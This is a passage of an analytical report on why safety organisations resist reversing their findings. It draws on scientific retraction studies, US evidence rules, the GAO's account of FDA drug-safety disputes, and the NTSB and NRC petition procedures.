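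The FDA's audiences also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In the 1980s, patients with AIDS and cancer criticised the agency for approving drugs too slowly. If it withdrew a drug, safety advocates might trust it more while patients who relied on the drug trusted it less, so fear for its reputation could push the agency either to withdraw the drug or to keep it on the market.

### What happens to scientists who admit errors

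The worked example assumes that an organisation loses half its reputation when it admits an error. Evidence from science suggests that the loss can be much smaller. Journals retract papers that turn out to be seriously wrong, whether the authors or somebody else reported the problem. Researchers can then see whether other scientists cite the authors' earlier work less often.

Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, compared these two kinds of retraction using a large citation database. The researchers found 1,423 retractions, and in only 22 percent of them had authors reported the error themselves. For their main analysis, the researchers took 1,737 authors with a single retraction and matched those authors' earlier papers with others that had similar citation counts. When somebody else had reported the error, citations to the earlier papers fell by 4.7 percent in the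 first two years and by 12.5 percent after five or more. When the authors had reported it, there was no statistically significant fall.

Five or more years after retraction, citations to the retracted papers were down 86 percent if the authors had reported the error and 82 percent if they hadn't. The two groups differed mainly in how scientists treated the authors' other work.

Bayes' rule can explain this if competent people are better at finding their own mistakes. In the worked example, suppose that competent agencies find and admit 60 percent of their errors and incompetent ones admit only 10 percent. Among agencies that admit an error, competent ones then have a weight of 0.024 (0.04 × 0.60) and incompetent ones a weight of 0.006 (0.06 × 0.10). The probability that such an agency is competent is 0.024/0.030, or 0.80, the same as before. If somebody else reveals the error, the probability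 falls to about 0.23. An admission can therefore leave an agency's reputation undamaged if outsiders take it as a sign that the agency checks its own work.

A less encouraging explanation is that the errors scientists report themselves differ from those that others report. Lu and colleagues note that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain. An author who has faked data is unlikely to request a retraction.

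Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) provide a partial check in *The Career Effects of Scandal* by separating mistakes from misconduct. They followed 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had had a paper retracted and 759 who hadn't. They counted citations only to earlier papers outside the retracted paper's narrow field, to avoid confusing distrust of an author with loss of interest in a topic. Citations fell by 10.7 percent overall, by 8.2 percent after mistakes and by 17.6 percent after misconduct.

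The 8.2 percent fall after mistakes suggests that innocence may not be enough to protect an author, and that reporting the error oneself may also matter. But Azoulay and colleagues counted cases of uncertain intent as mistakes, and the mistakes in their data could have come to light in any way. The two studies therefore cannot show how an author would have fared if somebody else had reported the same error.

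The penalty also falls unequally on a paper's coauthors. Jin and Jones (2018) report in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* that after a retraction, eminent coauthors lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent ones lost many, especially if they had worked with somebody eminent. If organisations assign blame in the same way, the junior staff who know most about an error may have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

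Some scientists stop publishing around the time of a retraction. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, found that 45.9 percent of retracted authors who had left publishing did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. The figure excludes retracted authors who were still publishing. Retracted authors left earlier than similar authors without a retraction, and the gap grew with the amount of attention the retraction received. Authors were more likely to leave around the time of a retraction for misconduct or plagiarism than for a mistake. Those who stayed kept and gained more collaborators than similar scientists without a retraction, although the collaborators they kept were generally less senior and less productive.

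People may also expect admitting an error to damage their reputation more than it does. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a result. Some imagined that the result was their own, and others that it was somebody else's. On a five-point scale where higher scores meant a worse reputation, scientists expected an average of 2.87 for themselves but gave other people 2.24. They rated another scientist better for admitting the error (2.09) than for insisting that the effect was real (2.38).

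In that experiment, the failed replication was already public. An organisation whose error has come out probably does better to admit it, as the worked example also implies. The experiment doesn't show whether the organisation should have admitted the error before anyone else knew.

Scientists who corrected their own work report mixed experiences. In *Opening the black box of article retractions*, some authors who retracted papers over data errors describe supportive colleagues and journals. Others say colleagues called them "self-saboteurs", and one now teaches students never to admit errors. *Are female scientists underrepresented in self-retractions for honest error?* quotes another researcher's view that science offers few incentives for honesty and that silence often seems easiest. Citation counts would not measure much of this discouragement.

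Admitting an error won't necessarily ruin a safety organisation's reputation, but it may still have consequences. A drug company may have to answer to thousands of people injured by its error, whereas a scientist who retracts a paper seldom has to answer to anyone the error injured.

### How a court can use an admission

US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. But Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows people to use an opposing party's own statements, including those its employees made about matters within their jobs. If a manufacturer writes that its earlier safety finding was wrong, or one of its engineers does so in an email, an injured customer may be able to show that document to the jury.

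A manufacturer's admission that its safety finding was wrong makes the error much easier for a customer to prove in court, and the review's files may show who knew about the problem and when. The admission does not settle a negligence case, because the customer must also show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, and even a careful company sometimes reaches a wrong conclusion.

A company can reduce the legal risk of a reversal by having lawyers run the review. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers, though not the underlying facts. Publishing what the lawyers learned can forfeit some of that protection. A company may therefore find and fix its error without telling outsiders, who continue to rely on the old finding.

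Ignoring a request to reopen a finding also carries legal risks. Many states allow juries to award punitive damages against a company that knowingly disregarded a danger, and an ignored request can help prove that the company knew, particularly if the request was specific and in writing.

### Later safety improvements

The law gives safety improvements more protection than admissions. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars an injured person from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the injury less likely. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that an improvement is weak evidence of fault, because a company may learn even from an accident it could not reasonably have prevented. The committee also wanted to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

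The protection is incomplete, because a court may admit the improvement for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury in question. If a company improves a valve in March, a customer injured by an old valve in February cannot use the improvement to prove negligence, but a customer injured by an old valve in June may be able to.

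Courts also disagree about whether the rule protects the investigation that leads to an improvement. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not protect tests a manufacturer ran after a crash. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), another appeals court treated a police department's internal investigation of an officer as a protected measure.

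Where courts follow the first approach, changing a product is legally safer than changing the finding about it. This could help explain why a manufacturer might ship a better valve but leave the old certificate unchanged.

Some judges doubt that companies put off improvements for fear of creating evidence. California bars the use of later safety improvements as evidence of negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court declined to apply that rule to strict liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness. The court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep an improvement out of evidence.

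This argument is strongest when a company is still selling the product. An admission mainly helps people who are already injured win their claims, while a correction prevents future injuries and the claims that would follow. A company with many past customers and few future ones therefore has more to lose from an admission and less to gain. That may matter little to the public if no harm is left to prevent, but if a discontinued drug causes cancer twenty years later, its former users need to know so that their doctors can look for it.

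The rules explain why a company might fear an admission, but not how often that fear determines its decisions. Companies seldom disclose that they dropped a review on legal advice. Better evidence comes from hospitals that promptly told patients about errors and then counted the legal claims that followed.

Federal regulators have less to fear from lawsuits than companies do. People can sue the US government for some kinds of negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court did let a family pursue a claim that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. But an ordinary decision about a drug's benefits and risks usually does involve policy judgement, so an FDA official who resists revisiting one is more likely to fear for the agency's reputation than to fear a damages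 award.

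## Review by the organisation that made the finding

*Self-review* is the re-examination of a finding by the people, office or organisation that made it. They already know the evidence, which saves time and prevents some mistakes. But they may be attached to their conclusion, and they have the most to lose from a reversal. Both effects appeared at the FDA in the early 2000s, when one office looked for dangers in drugs already on sale and the office that had approved those drugs decided how to respond.

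### An office that decided and an office that advised

The Office of New Drugs decided whether a drug could go on sale. After approval, the same office decided whether to seek a stronger warning, ask the company to restrict distribution, or propose withdrawing the approval. The Office of Drug Safety analysed reports of harm and sent its conclusions to the Office of New Drugs, but could not act on them itself.

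The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Drug Safety* (2006) shows that in the 2005 fiscal year the approval office had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. The safety office and its predecessors had had eight directors in ten years, four of them acting.

The approval office also strongly influenced what the safety office studied. In fiscal 2004, the safety office's main surveillance division completed about 600 analyses. The approval office had requested 71 percent of them, and the division had initiated only 7 percent itself. Because the division worked mostly on request, it probably spent most of its time on dangers that someone else already suspected.

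The GAO described the FDA's safety office as a consultant to the approval office. The FDA objected and called the two offices "co-equal partners", but the GAO kept the description because only the approval office could decide on regulatory action.

The offices also trusted different kinds of evidence. The approval office's decision-makers were physicians who worked mainly with clinical trials. The safety office's pharmacists and epidemiologists worked with reports of harm and studies of ordinary patients. Approval staff often considered this evidence "soft", according to *A Culture of Safety* (2007), part of a drug safety report that the FDA had commissioned from the Institute of Medicine.

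Both sides had reasonable arguments. Doctors and patients fail to report many harms, and a sick patient's death may have nothing to do with the drug. But trials can miss rare harms. The FDA generally recommended testing drugs meant for long-term use on 1,500 patients before approval. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is only about a 14 percent chance that it will kill anyone in a trial of that size. The offices would therefore sometimes have disagreed even if nobody had been defending an earlier decision.

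### The GAO's four drugs

The GAO did its study between December 2004 and March 2006, after congressional hearings had criticised the FDA for responding slowly to the dangers of antidepressants in children and of Vioxx. Its investigators read internal FDA documents, interviewed current and former staff, and reconstructed how the FDA had handled four drugs with serious safety problems. They warned that the four cases could not be generalised to other drugs, and they did not judge whether the FDA's scientific decisions were correct.

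| Drug and use | Danger | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arava, for rheumatoid arthritis | Liver failure | Whether the drug was the cause, and whether to withdraw it | Stronger warnings in 2003; still on sale in 2006 |
| Baycol, for high cholesterol | Severe muscle breakdown | None of substance | Company withdrew it in August 2001 |
| Bextra, for arthritis and period pain | Severe skin reactions, later also heart problems | Whether it needed the strongest type of warning | Strongest warning in December 2004; withdrawn in April 2005 |
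| Propulsid, for night-time heartburn | Dangerous heart rhythms | Whether changing the label was enough | Company announced its withdrawal in March 2000 |

Self-review worked quickly for Baycol. In April 2001, a safety evaluator told the medical officer in the FDA's approval office about deaths among patients taking the drug, especially those on the highest dose. The FDA had approved that dose only nine months earlier, but the medical officer agreed that the data were alarming. By August, the company had withdrawn the drug.

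Bextra took longer. In March 2004, safety staff recommended a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The FDA had received 13 times as many reports of severe skin reactions for Bextra as for Vioxx, relative to how much patients used each drug. The approval office disagreed and asked for a comparison with an antibiotic. Safety staff considered this inappropriate because patients took the antibiotic for acute, potentially fatal infections and Bextra for chronic pain. They did the analysis anyway, and Bextra still had the higher rate. The approval office changed its mind in August, after a further comparison, this time with three similar painkillers. It may have had a good reason for each request, but the requests took five months and didn't change the safety staff's conclusion.

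In February 2005, two committees of outside experts advising the FDA voted 17 to 13, with two abstentions, that Bextra should stay on sale. Two months later, the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw it anyway, citing the heart risk, the unpredictable skin reactions and the lack of any special benefit. So an agency can overturn its own approval even when its advisers vote to keep the drug on sale. But Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, a related drug, only seven months earlier, and Congress was paying close attention, so the FDA may have thought that another mistake was unusually likely to become public.

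People in the FDA's approval office disagreed about Propulsid. By December 1997, the office's medical officer for the drug had concluded that it should come off the market, which suggests that knowing a file well does not always make someone loyal to the original finding. After a meeting with senior managers, the FDA chose to keep working with the company on the label. It strengthened the boxed warning in 1998, but a study it had helped to fund later found that the new warning did not significantly reduce use by patients who should not have been taking the drug. By May 1998, the agency had received 187 reports of heart problems, including 38 deaths, although a report does not prove that the drug was responsible.

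### Arava step by step

Arava's history is especially relevant because an outside group formally asked the FDA to reverse its approval. The GAO reconstructed it month by month.

The FDA approved Arava in September 1998 with a label noting that the drug had raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, in a significant number of trial patients. In March 2001, a safety evaluator found 11 reports of liver failure and fatal hepatitis among users and recommended that the label mention liver-related deaths. The evaluator's division director agreed, but the approval office disagreed because it was unsure that Arava had caused the injuries and thought the existing label was adequate.

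A year later, the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to take Arava off the market, and the approval office asked the safety office for an analysis. In August 2002, safety staff reported a substantially increased risk of acute liver failure and recommended withdrawal. The approval office disagreed again, and in October it set up a panel of senior officials, including managers from both offices, to vote on whether Arava had caused the injury in each of 16 American cases. A majority thought Arava was the likely cause in only two.

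That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because judging cases one at a time can make a danger look smaller than it is. If each of the other 14 cases had a 30 percent chance of being due to Arava, a panel would be right to say of each one that the drug probably did not cause it, but on average the drug would have caused about four of the 14.

It is also unclear whether the safety staff were right. They submitted their final recommendation in November, and the directors of their own office and the larger office above it both rejected it. The approval office hired outside consultants, including two liver specialists, who found no definite case of liver failure caused by Arava but considered some cases possible. A safety evaluator who had not worked on the American cases then examined 13 foreign ones and found a possible link, in line with the safety staff's earlier analysis.

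In March 2003, the approval office took Arava to an advisory committee of outside experts. It presented its own analysis of the reports and did not let safety staff present theirs, which it thought lacked scientific merit. The committee voted unanimously that Arava's benefits outweighed its risks. The committee may well have been right, but its vote would be stronger evidence if it had heard from the safety staff who disagreed.

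That month, the two top officials of the FDA's drug centre, which contained both offices, criticised the safety staff's work in a memo, accusing them of a "bias toward concluding that the risk is as large as possible". The safety staff asked for a policy that would let them present safety data at such meetings. According to an FDA official, nobody replied in writing.

In June 2003, the FDA approved a new label that mentioned severe liver injuries, some fatal. The safety evaluator had recommended a very similar label 27 months earlier. The agency rejected Public Citizen's petition in March 2004, two years after receiving it.

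The FDA told the GAO that the Arava case showed how its process could reach consensus. About 20 people from both offices had discussed the liver cases at two meetings, and the group had found the reports unconvincing. In 2010, however, the agency moved towards the safety staff's view of the danger by adding severe liver injury to Arava's boxed warning. It did not accept their remedy, and kept the drug on sale.

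### No agreed threshold for action

The GAO found that the FDA had no established criteria for deciding which safety action to take or when. Officials said they often relied on the judgement of whoever was reviewing the data. Two internal reports in 2000, on Propulsid and the diabetes drug Rezulin, had already recommended a more consistent approach. The GAO thought the FDA might have settled some of the disagreements sooner, including the one over Bextra, if it had had set criteria.

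The FDA correctly replied that no single formula could weigh a drug's risks against its benefits. But a rule could still require the agency to review a drug again without fixing the outcome. For example, it could require a new review whenever a drug's rate of serious reports exceeded five times that of similar drugs, as Bextra's did.

The safety office also did not track what happened to its recommendations. When the GAO asked the office for a summary of the safety actions its staff had recommended in 2004, it could not provide one. Several staff members said their analyses disappeared into a "black hole" or an "abyss". The head of the approval office conceded that his staff probably did not explain why they had rejected some recommendations. Without records, nobody could count how often the approval office had overruled the safety office, or how often those decisions had later turned out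 to be wrong.

In November 2004, the FDA introduced a trial procedure for staff who disagreed with a safety decision, but nobody had used it by February 2006. The director of the drug centre, who oversaw both the approval and the safety reviews, decided with an ombudsman whether to hear a dispute. The director then appointed the chair of the panel that would hear it and made the final decision. The GAO recommended making the procedure more independent, tracking the safety office's recommendations, finishing a long-delayed policy on major safety decisions, and clarifying the safety office's role at advisory meetings. The FDA called the GAO's conclusions reasonable but did not comment on these recommendations.

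### Disagreement at the time of approval

Disagreements before approval are easier to study, because the FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments of the drugs it approves. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) covers all 174 new drugs and other therapies that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. Reviewers had disagreed about 42 of them, over issues such as safety, which patients should receive them, or whether to approve them. The researchers checked whether the FDA had later added or strengthened a warning, issued a safety communication, or withdrawn the product for safety reasons.

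The FDA later took safety action on 38.1 percent of the disputed drugs and 62.1 percent of the others, although one might expect the disputed drugs to cause more trouble. The relative risk was 0.61 (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.92), so the true difference could be quite small or very large. The study can't show that disagreements caused the difference, because they weren't assigned at random.

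Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement leads the FDA to take precautions earlier. In support of this, 47.7 percent of the disputed drugs already had a boxed warning at approval, compared with 31.1 percent of the others. But the extra warnings could explain at most about 17 percentage points of the 24-point gap in later action, and only if each one had made later action on that drug unnecessary. Other precautions, such as approving a drug for fewer patients, might account for the rest.

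The study counts the FDA's actions, not the patients harmed by the drugs, so its result may have other explanations. Managers who approved a drug over a reviewer's objection may be less willing to issue a later warning, because it could show that the reviewer was right. Disputed drugs may also have had fewer users, and so produced fewer reports. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the harm the drugs caused, allowing for how many people took them.

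The study still gives an organisation a reason to keep dissent on the record. If a reviewer's objection leads to an earlier warning, patients benefit immediately. If it doesn't, anyone who reopens the finding later can see which objection the agency rejected and why, and can check it against new evidence. This only works if reviewers feel free to object. In a 2003 government survey cited by the Institute of Medicine, 18 percent of the drug centre's reviewers who responded said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approving it, despite reservations.

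### Who should decide after approval

After Vioxx, some members of Congress, consumer groups and academics proposed moving safety decisions from the people who had approved the drugs to an independent centre within the FDA or a separate agency. Their case rests on the reasons for resistance already discussed. Approvers may want to justify their earlier decision or, as Carpenter argued, protect the agency's reputation for good approvals. The approval office also worked to deadlines that Congress had tied to drug company fees, and from 1992 to 2002 the FDA could not spend those fees on monitoring drugs after approval. A separate agency would have its own budget and no approvals to defend.

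The main argument against separation is that a drug's safety cannot be judged apart from its benefits. The approval office knew the trial results, the disease and the alternative treatments. People who see only reports of harm may withdraw a drug that most patients are better off taking. Critics inside the FDA already thought the safety staff were too cautious. A separate agency would also develop its own reputation to protect. It might be blamed for every danger it missed but seldom for removing a useful drug, and once it had publicly cleared a drug, it would have its own finding to defend.

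The Institute of Medicine preferred to strengthen the safety office within the FDA. Its committee recommended putting a member of that office on every team reviewing a new drug and giving the two offices joint authority over safety actions after approval. It found the imbalance between them unhealthy and compared the FDA's attitudes to the sunk-cost errors that management scholars had observed elsewhere. The committee based its view of the agency's culture partly on confidential discussions with more than 30 current staff, who may not have been typical. It accepted that Congress might have to impose a larger reorganisation if the committee's recommendations failed to restore public trust.

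The effect of sharing authority between the FDA's approval and safety offices depends on whether both must agree or either can act alone. Suppose the approval office would act against 50 percent of drugs dangerous enough to require action and, by mistake, against 5 percent of other drugs. The safety office would act against 80 and 20 percent, and the offices judge independently. If both must agree, the FDA acts against only 40 percent of the dangerous drugs, fewer than when the approval office decides alone, but it wrongly acts against just 1 percent of the others. If either can act, the FDA acts against 90 percent of the dangerous drugs but wrongly acts against 24 percent of the others. Giving the safety office an equal vote could therefore make the agency slower to act unless somebody can break a tie.

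Putting safety staff on approval teams also has a drawback. They would learn about a drug's benefits and could raise concerns before anyone took it, but they would also have helped to approve it. If they later reviewed reports of harm, they might be as attached to the approval as the rest of the team. The FDA could avoid this by giving the later review to different safety staff, much as European regulators appoint new lead assessors when a company asks them to re-examine an opinion.

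There was also a case for leaving the division of work alone and giving the FDA stronger powers. Several staff members told the GAO that the offices agreed most of the time. The Institute of Medicine's *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety* (2007) explains that after approval, the agency could not order a company to change a label or restrict sales. It had to negotiate with companies, which often argued strongly against new warnings. An independent safety agency with the same powers would have faced the same delays. But stronger powers would not have settled the dispute over Arava, because the approval office doubted that there was a problem to fix.

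### Changes since 2007

Congress mostly chose to give the FDA better tools. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency require studies, order some label changes, and restrict how companies distribute risky drugs. The FDA could now correct part of a finding without having to either negotiate a warning or withdraw the drug entirely. Congress left approval and safety within one agency but required a report on how the two offices worked together, as HHS, the department that oversees the FDA, explained in that report.

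In its response to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA promised safety "report cards" on new drugs and faster detection of problems. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the response covered only changes the agency could make by itself. The balance between the offices shifted slowly, and in 2009 the GAO was still recommending that the FDA plan how to prepare the safety office for more authority.

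It is hard to tell how much these changes helped. Eadie and colleagues found that 98 of the 174 products approved from 2011 to 2015 had at least one later safety action, so the FDA regularly revises what it says about drugs. But they did not compare these products with earlier ones, and even a rise in safety actions could mean either that the agency was catching more problems or that it was approving riskier drugs. A better test would be how long the FDA takes to act after its staff first recognise a danger, but that requires the kind of tracking that the GAO found missing.

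Recent withdrawals show that the people who approved a drug do not always defend it. In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing its own approval of Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, because a later trial had failed to confirm the drug's benefit. The company fought the proposal, and Makena kept its approval for another two and a half years, until April 2023.

Makena had received accelerated approval, which depends on further trials. Congress shortened the procedure for withdrawing such drugs in December 2022. A company can now appeal in writing to the FDA's commissioner, or to an official who took no part in proposing the withdrawal and whose superiors, other than the commissioner, took no part either. The FDA used the new procedure to withdraw Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, in February 2024. The head of its separate centre for biological products decided the company's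 appeal. Companies still sometimes agree to withdraw a drug when the FDA asks, as Intercept did with its liver drug Ocaliva in September 2025.

The 2022 law requires an independent decision-maker when a company objects to losing an approval. It does not give the same right to people who ask the FDA to withdraw a drug and are refused, as Public Citizen was when it asked the FDA to withdraw Arava.

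## How requests are admitted and how often they succeed

An *admission rule* is the test a request must pass before an organisation will examine its substance. The NTSB and the NRC publish their rules. Petitioners ask the NTSB to change what it has written about an accident, whereas they ask the NRC to act against a company it licenses, such as the operator of a nuclear plant, and so challenge the NRC's earlier judgement only indirectly.

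### Petitioning the NTSB

Under section 845.32 of its regulations, the NTSB considers petitions only from parties to the investigation, such as the aircraft's manufacturer, or from other people with a direct interest in it. An engineer with no connection to the crash cannot petition, however good the argument, although a neighbouring rule lets any interested person send the Board new evidence.

A petitioner can offer new evidence or argue that the findings are wrong. New evidence must come with sworn statements or authenticated documents, or an explanation of why there are none. The petitioner must also explain why the evidence was not available before the Board adopted its findings. A claim of error needs only detailed grounds, so a new analysis of old radar data can qualify as a claim of error even if it would not qualify as new evidence.

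The Board refuses petitions that repeat positions it has already heard, including findings that a party proposed during the investigation. This saves it from considering the same argument twice. But if investigators misunderstood a good argument the first time, the petitioner has to find something different to say. This is hardest for parties who argued their case most fully during the investigation.

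The petitioner sends copies to the other parties, who have 90 days to comment, and the Board normally decides without a hearing. The rule sets no deadline for filing a petition or for answering one. In 2015 the Board received a petition about the 1959 crash that killed the singer Buddy Holly, according to JD Supra.

In June 2013, a group petitioned the NTSB about the July 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800 and submitted 20 FBI witness documents that it said the NTSB had never had. The NTSB replied that one member of the group had raised many of the same issues in a 2002 petition, which the NTSB had denied in full. It denied the new petition too, in 2014, but it discussed the group's analyses and documents in its reply instead of using the repetition rule to avoid considering them.

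### Why courts won't review a refusal

A petitioner who loses cannot take the NTSB to court. Judge Griffith explained why in the federal appeals court ruling *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015). Georgina Joshi and her four passengers died in April 2006 when the plane she was flying crashed near an Indiana airport. The NTSB concluded that her actions during the approach were the likely cause. Her father, Yatish Joshi, hired an engineering firm, which reanalysed radar data, radio transmissions and witness statements and concluded that she had probably swerved to avoid another aircraft. He also sent the Board a letter in which the Justice Department, which had settled his lawsuit over air traffic control, conceded that a court could find that controllers' negligence was a cause.

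The NTSB examined this material and rejected it. It considered the firm's methods flawed, thought the new witness statements were consistent with its own report, and concluded that the controllers had followed proper procedures. The letter was weak evidence of a mistake because the government had settled on the ground that it might lose and had said it would contest the claims at trial.

The appeals court could review only final orders of the NTSB, so it did not decide who was right about the crash. A final order must determine someone's rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. The judges reasoned that the Board's accident reports have no such consequences because the law keeps them out of damages suits. Joshi said the reports had caused reputational, financial and emotional harm, but the court called these effects practical rather than legal. It treated the denial of his petition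 the same way, noting that the NTSB had created the petition procedure itself and no statute required it. Another appeals court agreed later that year. The Supreme Court declined to hear Joshi's case in January 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board*.

Keeping the reports out of damages suits lets the Board revise a finding without giving either side new evidence, which makes an error easier to admit. But it also means that no judge can order the Board to reconsider, so a petitioner depends on the Board's willingness to do so.

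### The crash of N525EG

On November 30, 2018, a Cessna Citation registered as N525EG left southern Indiana for Chicago, rolled left in cloud and crashed, killing the pilot and two passengers. It had Tamarack Aerospace's ATLAS system, which combined winglets (upturned wingtips) with a small movable surface on each wing to offset sudden loads. If only the left surface swings up, the left wing loses lift and the aircraft rolls left.

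In November 2021, the NTSB concluded that this had probably happened, for reasons it could not determine. Its *Aviation Accident Final Report* (2021) classed the accident as a flight control malfunction or failure. According to Aviation Week's *Uncontrolled Roll, A Cessna 525A Loses Control Part 2*, investigators relied heavily on witness marks, which parts leave on one another in a crash and which can show the parts' positions. The investigators also knew of a similar roll over Bournemouth, England, in April 2019, from which the pilot recovered. British investigators had traced it to a short circuit in the left control unit, caused by a loose screw or washer. The NTSB's investigators found no record of an uncommanded roll in Citations of this family that lacked ATLAS.

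Tamarack's business was harmed long before the Board reached a conclusion. In May 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all 91 aircraft fitted with ATLAS. It cited the unfinished investigation and six reports of uncommanded rolls, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NTSB reverses findings that pinned fatal accident on Tamarack winglets*. Tamarack filed for bankruptcy protection soon after. Under the reasoning in *Joshi*, this kind of harm would not have entitled the company to court review of the report.

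Tamarack petitioned in January 2022, arguing that the report contained several factual errors. The company had been part of the group that examined the aircraft's systems, and it had sent the Board a supplemental submission in October 2021, shortly before the report came out. The repetition rule could therefore exclude any argument the petition repeated from that submission.

The Board granted the petition in part. Its revised report, dated February 23, 2024, gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to regain control after a left roll that began for unknown reasons. In its letter to Tamarack, quoted in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Extremely Unusual NTSB Reconsideration and Reversal Applauded by Tamarack* (2024), the Board agreed that there was not enough evidence to conclude that the left actuator was extended at impact or that ATLAS had caused the roll. It also revised its discussion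 of the witness marks, some bent pins in a control unit, and the British incident.

The Board decided that it had claimed more than the evidence could support. It did not clear ATLAS or identify another cause of the roll. An admission rule that accepted only new facts might have excluded this petition, since the Board changed its mind mainly because the evidence it already had was weak.

Tamarack's president told AOPA that the petition had moved the case to the agency's national level, where a new investigator looked at it "with fresh eyes". The reversal could be due to that change or to the strength of Tamarack's arguments, and one case is not enough to tell which mattered. The Board's members still made the final decision. A former NTSB investigator objects to this in Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aviation Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXXVII*, because the members are political appointees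 and usually not engineers. He also points out that if ATLAS was not to blame, the real cause went unaddressed for years. The Board took about 25 months to answer the petition, and Tamarack settled all claims over the crash in early 2023, while it was still waiting.

AIN's *NTSB Revises Probable Cause for Citation Accident* (2024) calls the revision a rare case of a successful petition. Without a count of petitions, "rare" could mean that the Board refuses most of them or that few people file them.

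### Petitioning the NRC

Section 2.206 of the NRC's regulations lets any person, even one with no direct interest in the plant, ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or to take other suitable action. The NRC treats these petitions as requests for enforcement, not as appeals against its own decisions. But a claim that a licensed plant is unsafe often implies that the NRC was wrong to license it. The NRC's *Desktop Guide* (2021) for staff who handle petitions says they may treat a request to withdraw approval of a licence renewal as a request to modify, suspend or revoke the licence.

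A petitioner who succeeds by the indirect route may not get the original finding reopened, because the NRC can order a plant to replace a pump without revisiting the analysis that led it to accept the old one.

NRC staff first screen each petition within five business days. They reject spoken requests, general opposition to nuclear power and claims without supporting facts. They send some requests elsewhere, including complaints about the NRC's rules and allegations that a company deliberately broke them. They also generally exclude issues already raised in a pending NRC hearing about the same plant. The remaining petitions must contain information that could reasonably lead to enforcement, though not necessarily to the action the petitioner wants.

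A petition review board, chaired by a senior manager, then considers whether to accept the petition. It meets within three weeks, or sooner if the petition calls for immediate action such as shutting down a reactor. The petitioner must provide facts that justify further inquiry. Those facts are enough if the staff have never reviewed the issue. If they have, the petitioner normally also has to show that the earlier review left the issue unresolved, that its conclusion does not fit the facts in the petition, or that there is significant new information. The board may also accept a petition because it needs detailed analysis.

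Information is "new" under the guide if the staff have not already received or evaluated it in response to the issue. Unlike an NTSB petitioner, the petitioner does not have to explain why the information did not turn up earlier. But staff use their own technical judgement to decide whether an earlier review resolved an issue. If that review contained a mistake they still don't recognise, they may reject the petition because of the conclusion it challenges.

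The petitioner can meet the board to respond to its initial assessment. The NRC aims to accept or close the petition within 90 days. For an accepted petition, it aims to propose a decision within another 120 days and issue the final decision within 45 days after comments close. Even on schedule, that takes more than eight months, not counting the comment period. The board can also suspend a petition while another review is under way, such as the one that followed the Fukushima nuclear accident.

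An office director grants the petition in full or in part, or denies it. The Commission, which heads the agency, may review that decision on its own initiative within 25 days, but does not accept requests to do so. But petitions and final decisions are public, so if an accident follows a refusal, journalists can find the warning and the agency's reasons for rejecting it. Even a denied petition can therefore make a mistake more damaging to the NRC.

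### The 2017 audit

The NRC's inspector general, its internal auditor, examined the procedure between February and June 2017. The NRC OIG's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) covers the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. The NRC had not issued an order in response to any of them.

The auditors found that staff had difficulty applying the criteria for rejecting petitions. Some staff said the criteria were subjective. One criterion allowed staff to reject a petition if a "proceeding" was under way, but the agency had no clear or consistent definition of a proceeding. The auditors warned that staff could therefore wrongly reject or accept petitions.

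In 2003 the NRC promised to assess the procedure periodically, but the auditors found no formal assessment in its records, and none of the managers and staff they interviewed knew of one. The agency therefore did not know how much time it spent on petitions, although some staff reported spending more than 150 hours on one. It also missed some of its own deadlines, in one case by 56 days.

Some petitioners complained that their petitions were reviewed by the same people who had made the original decisions. The 2021 guide partly addresses this by instructing managers to look for board members who are impartial and did not play an integral part in forming the staff's position, "to the extent practicable". That qualification matters because the few people who understand a specialised question may all have worked on it before.

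The audit is better evidence of an unreliable procedure than of wrong decisions. The auditors concluded that staff followed the guidance they had and documented their reasons. They examined only four petitions in detail and did not judge whether the NRC should have granted any of the 38. The agency agreed with both recommendations, to clarify the criteria and to make sure that assessments took place.

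### Counting successes at the NRC

NRC petitioners succeed almost never or about a third of the time, depending on how success is defined. The lowest of the counts that go back to 1975 comes from a June 2012 order by an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel that hears cases within the NRC. While considering demands for better reactor vents and spent fuel storage, the board asked the staff to list every decision since January 1975 that had given a 2.206 petitioner the substantive relief requested.

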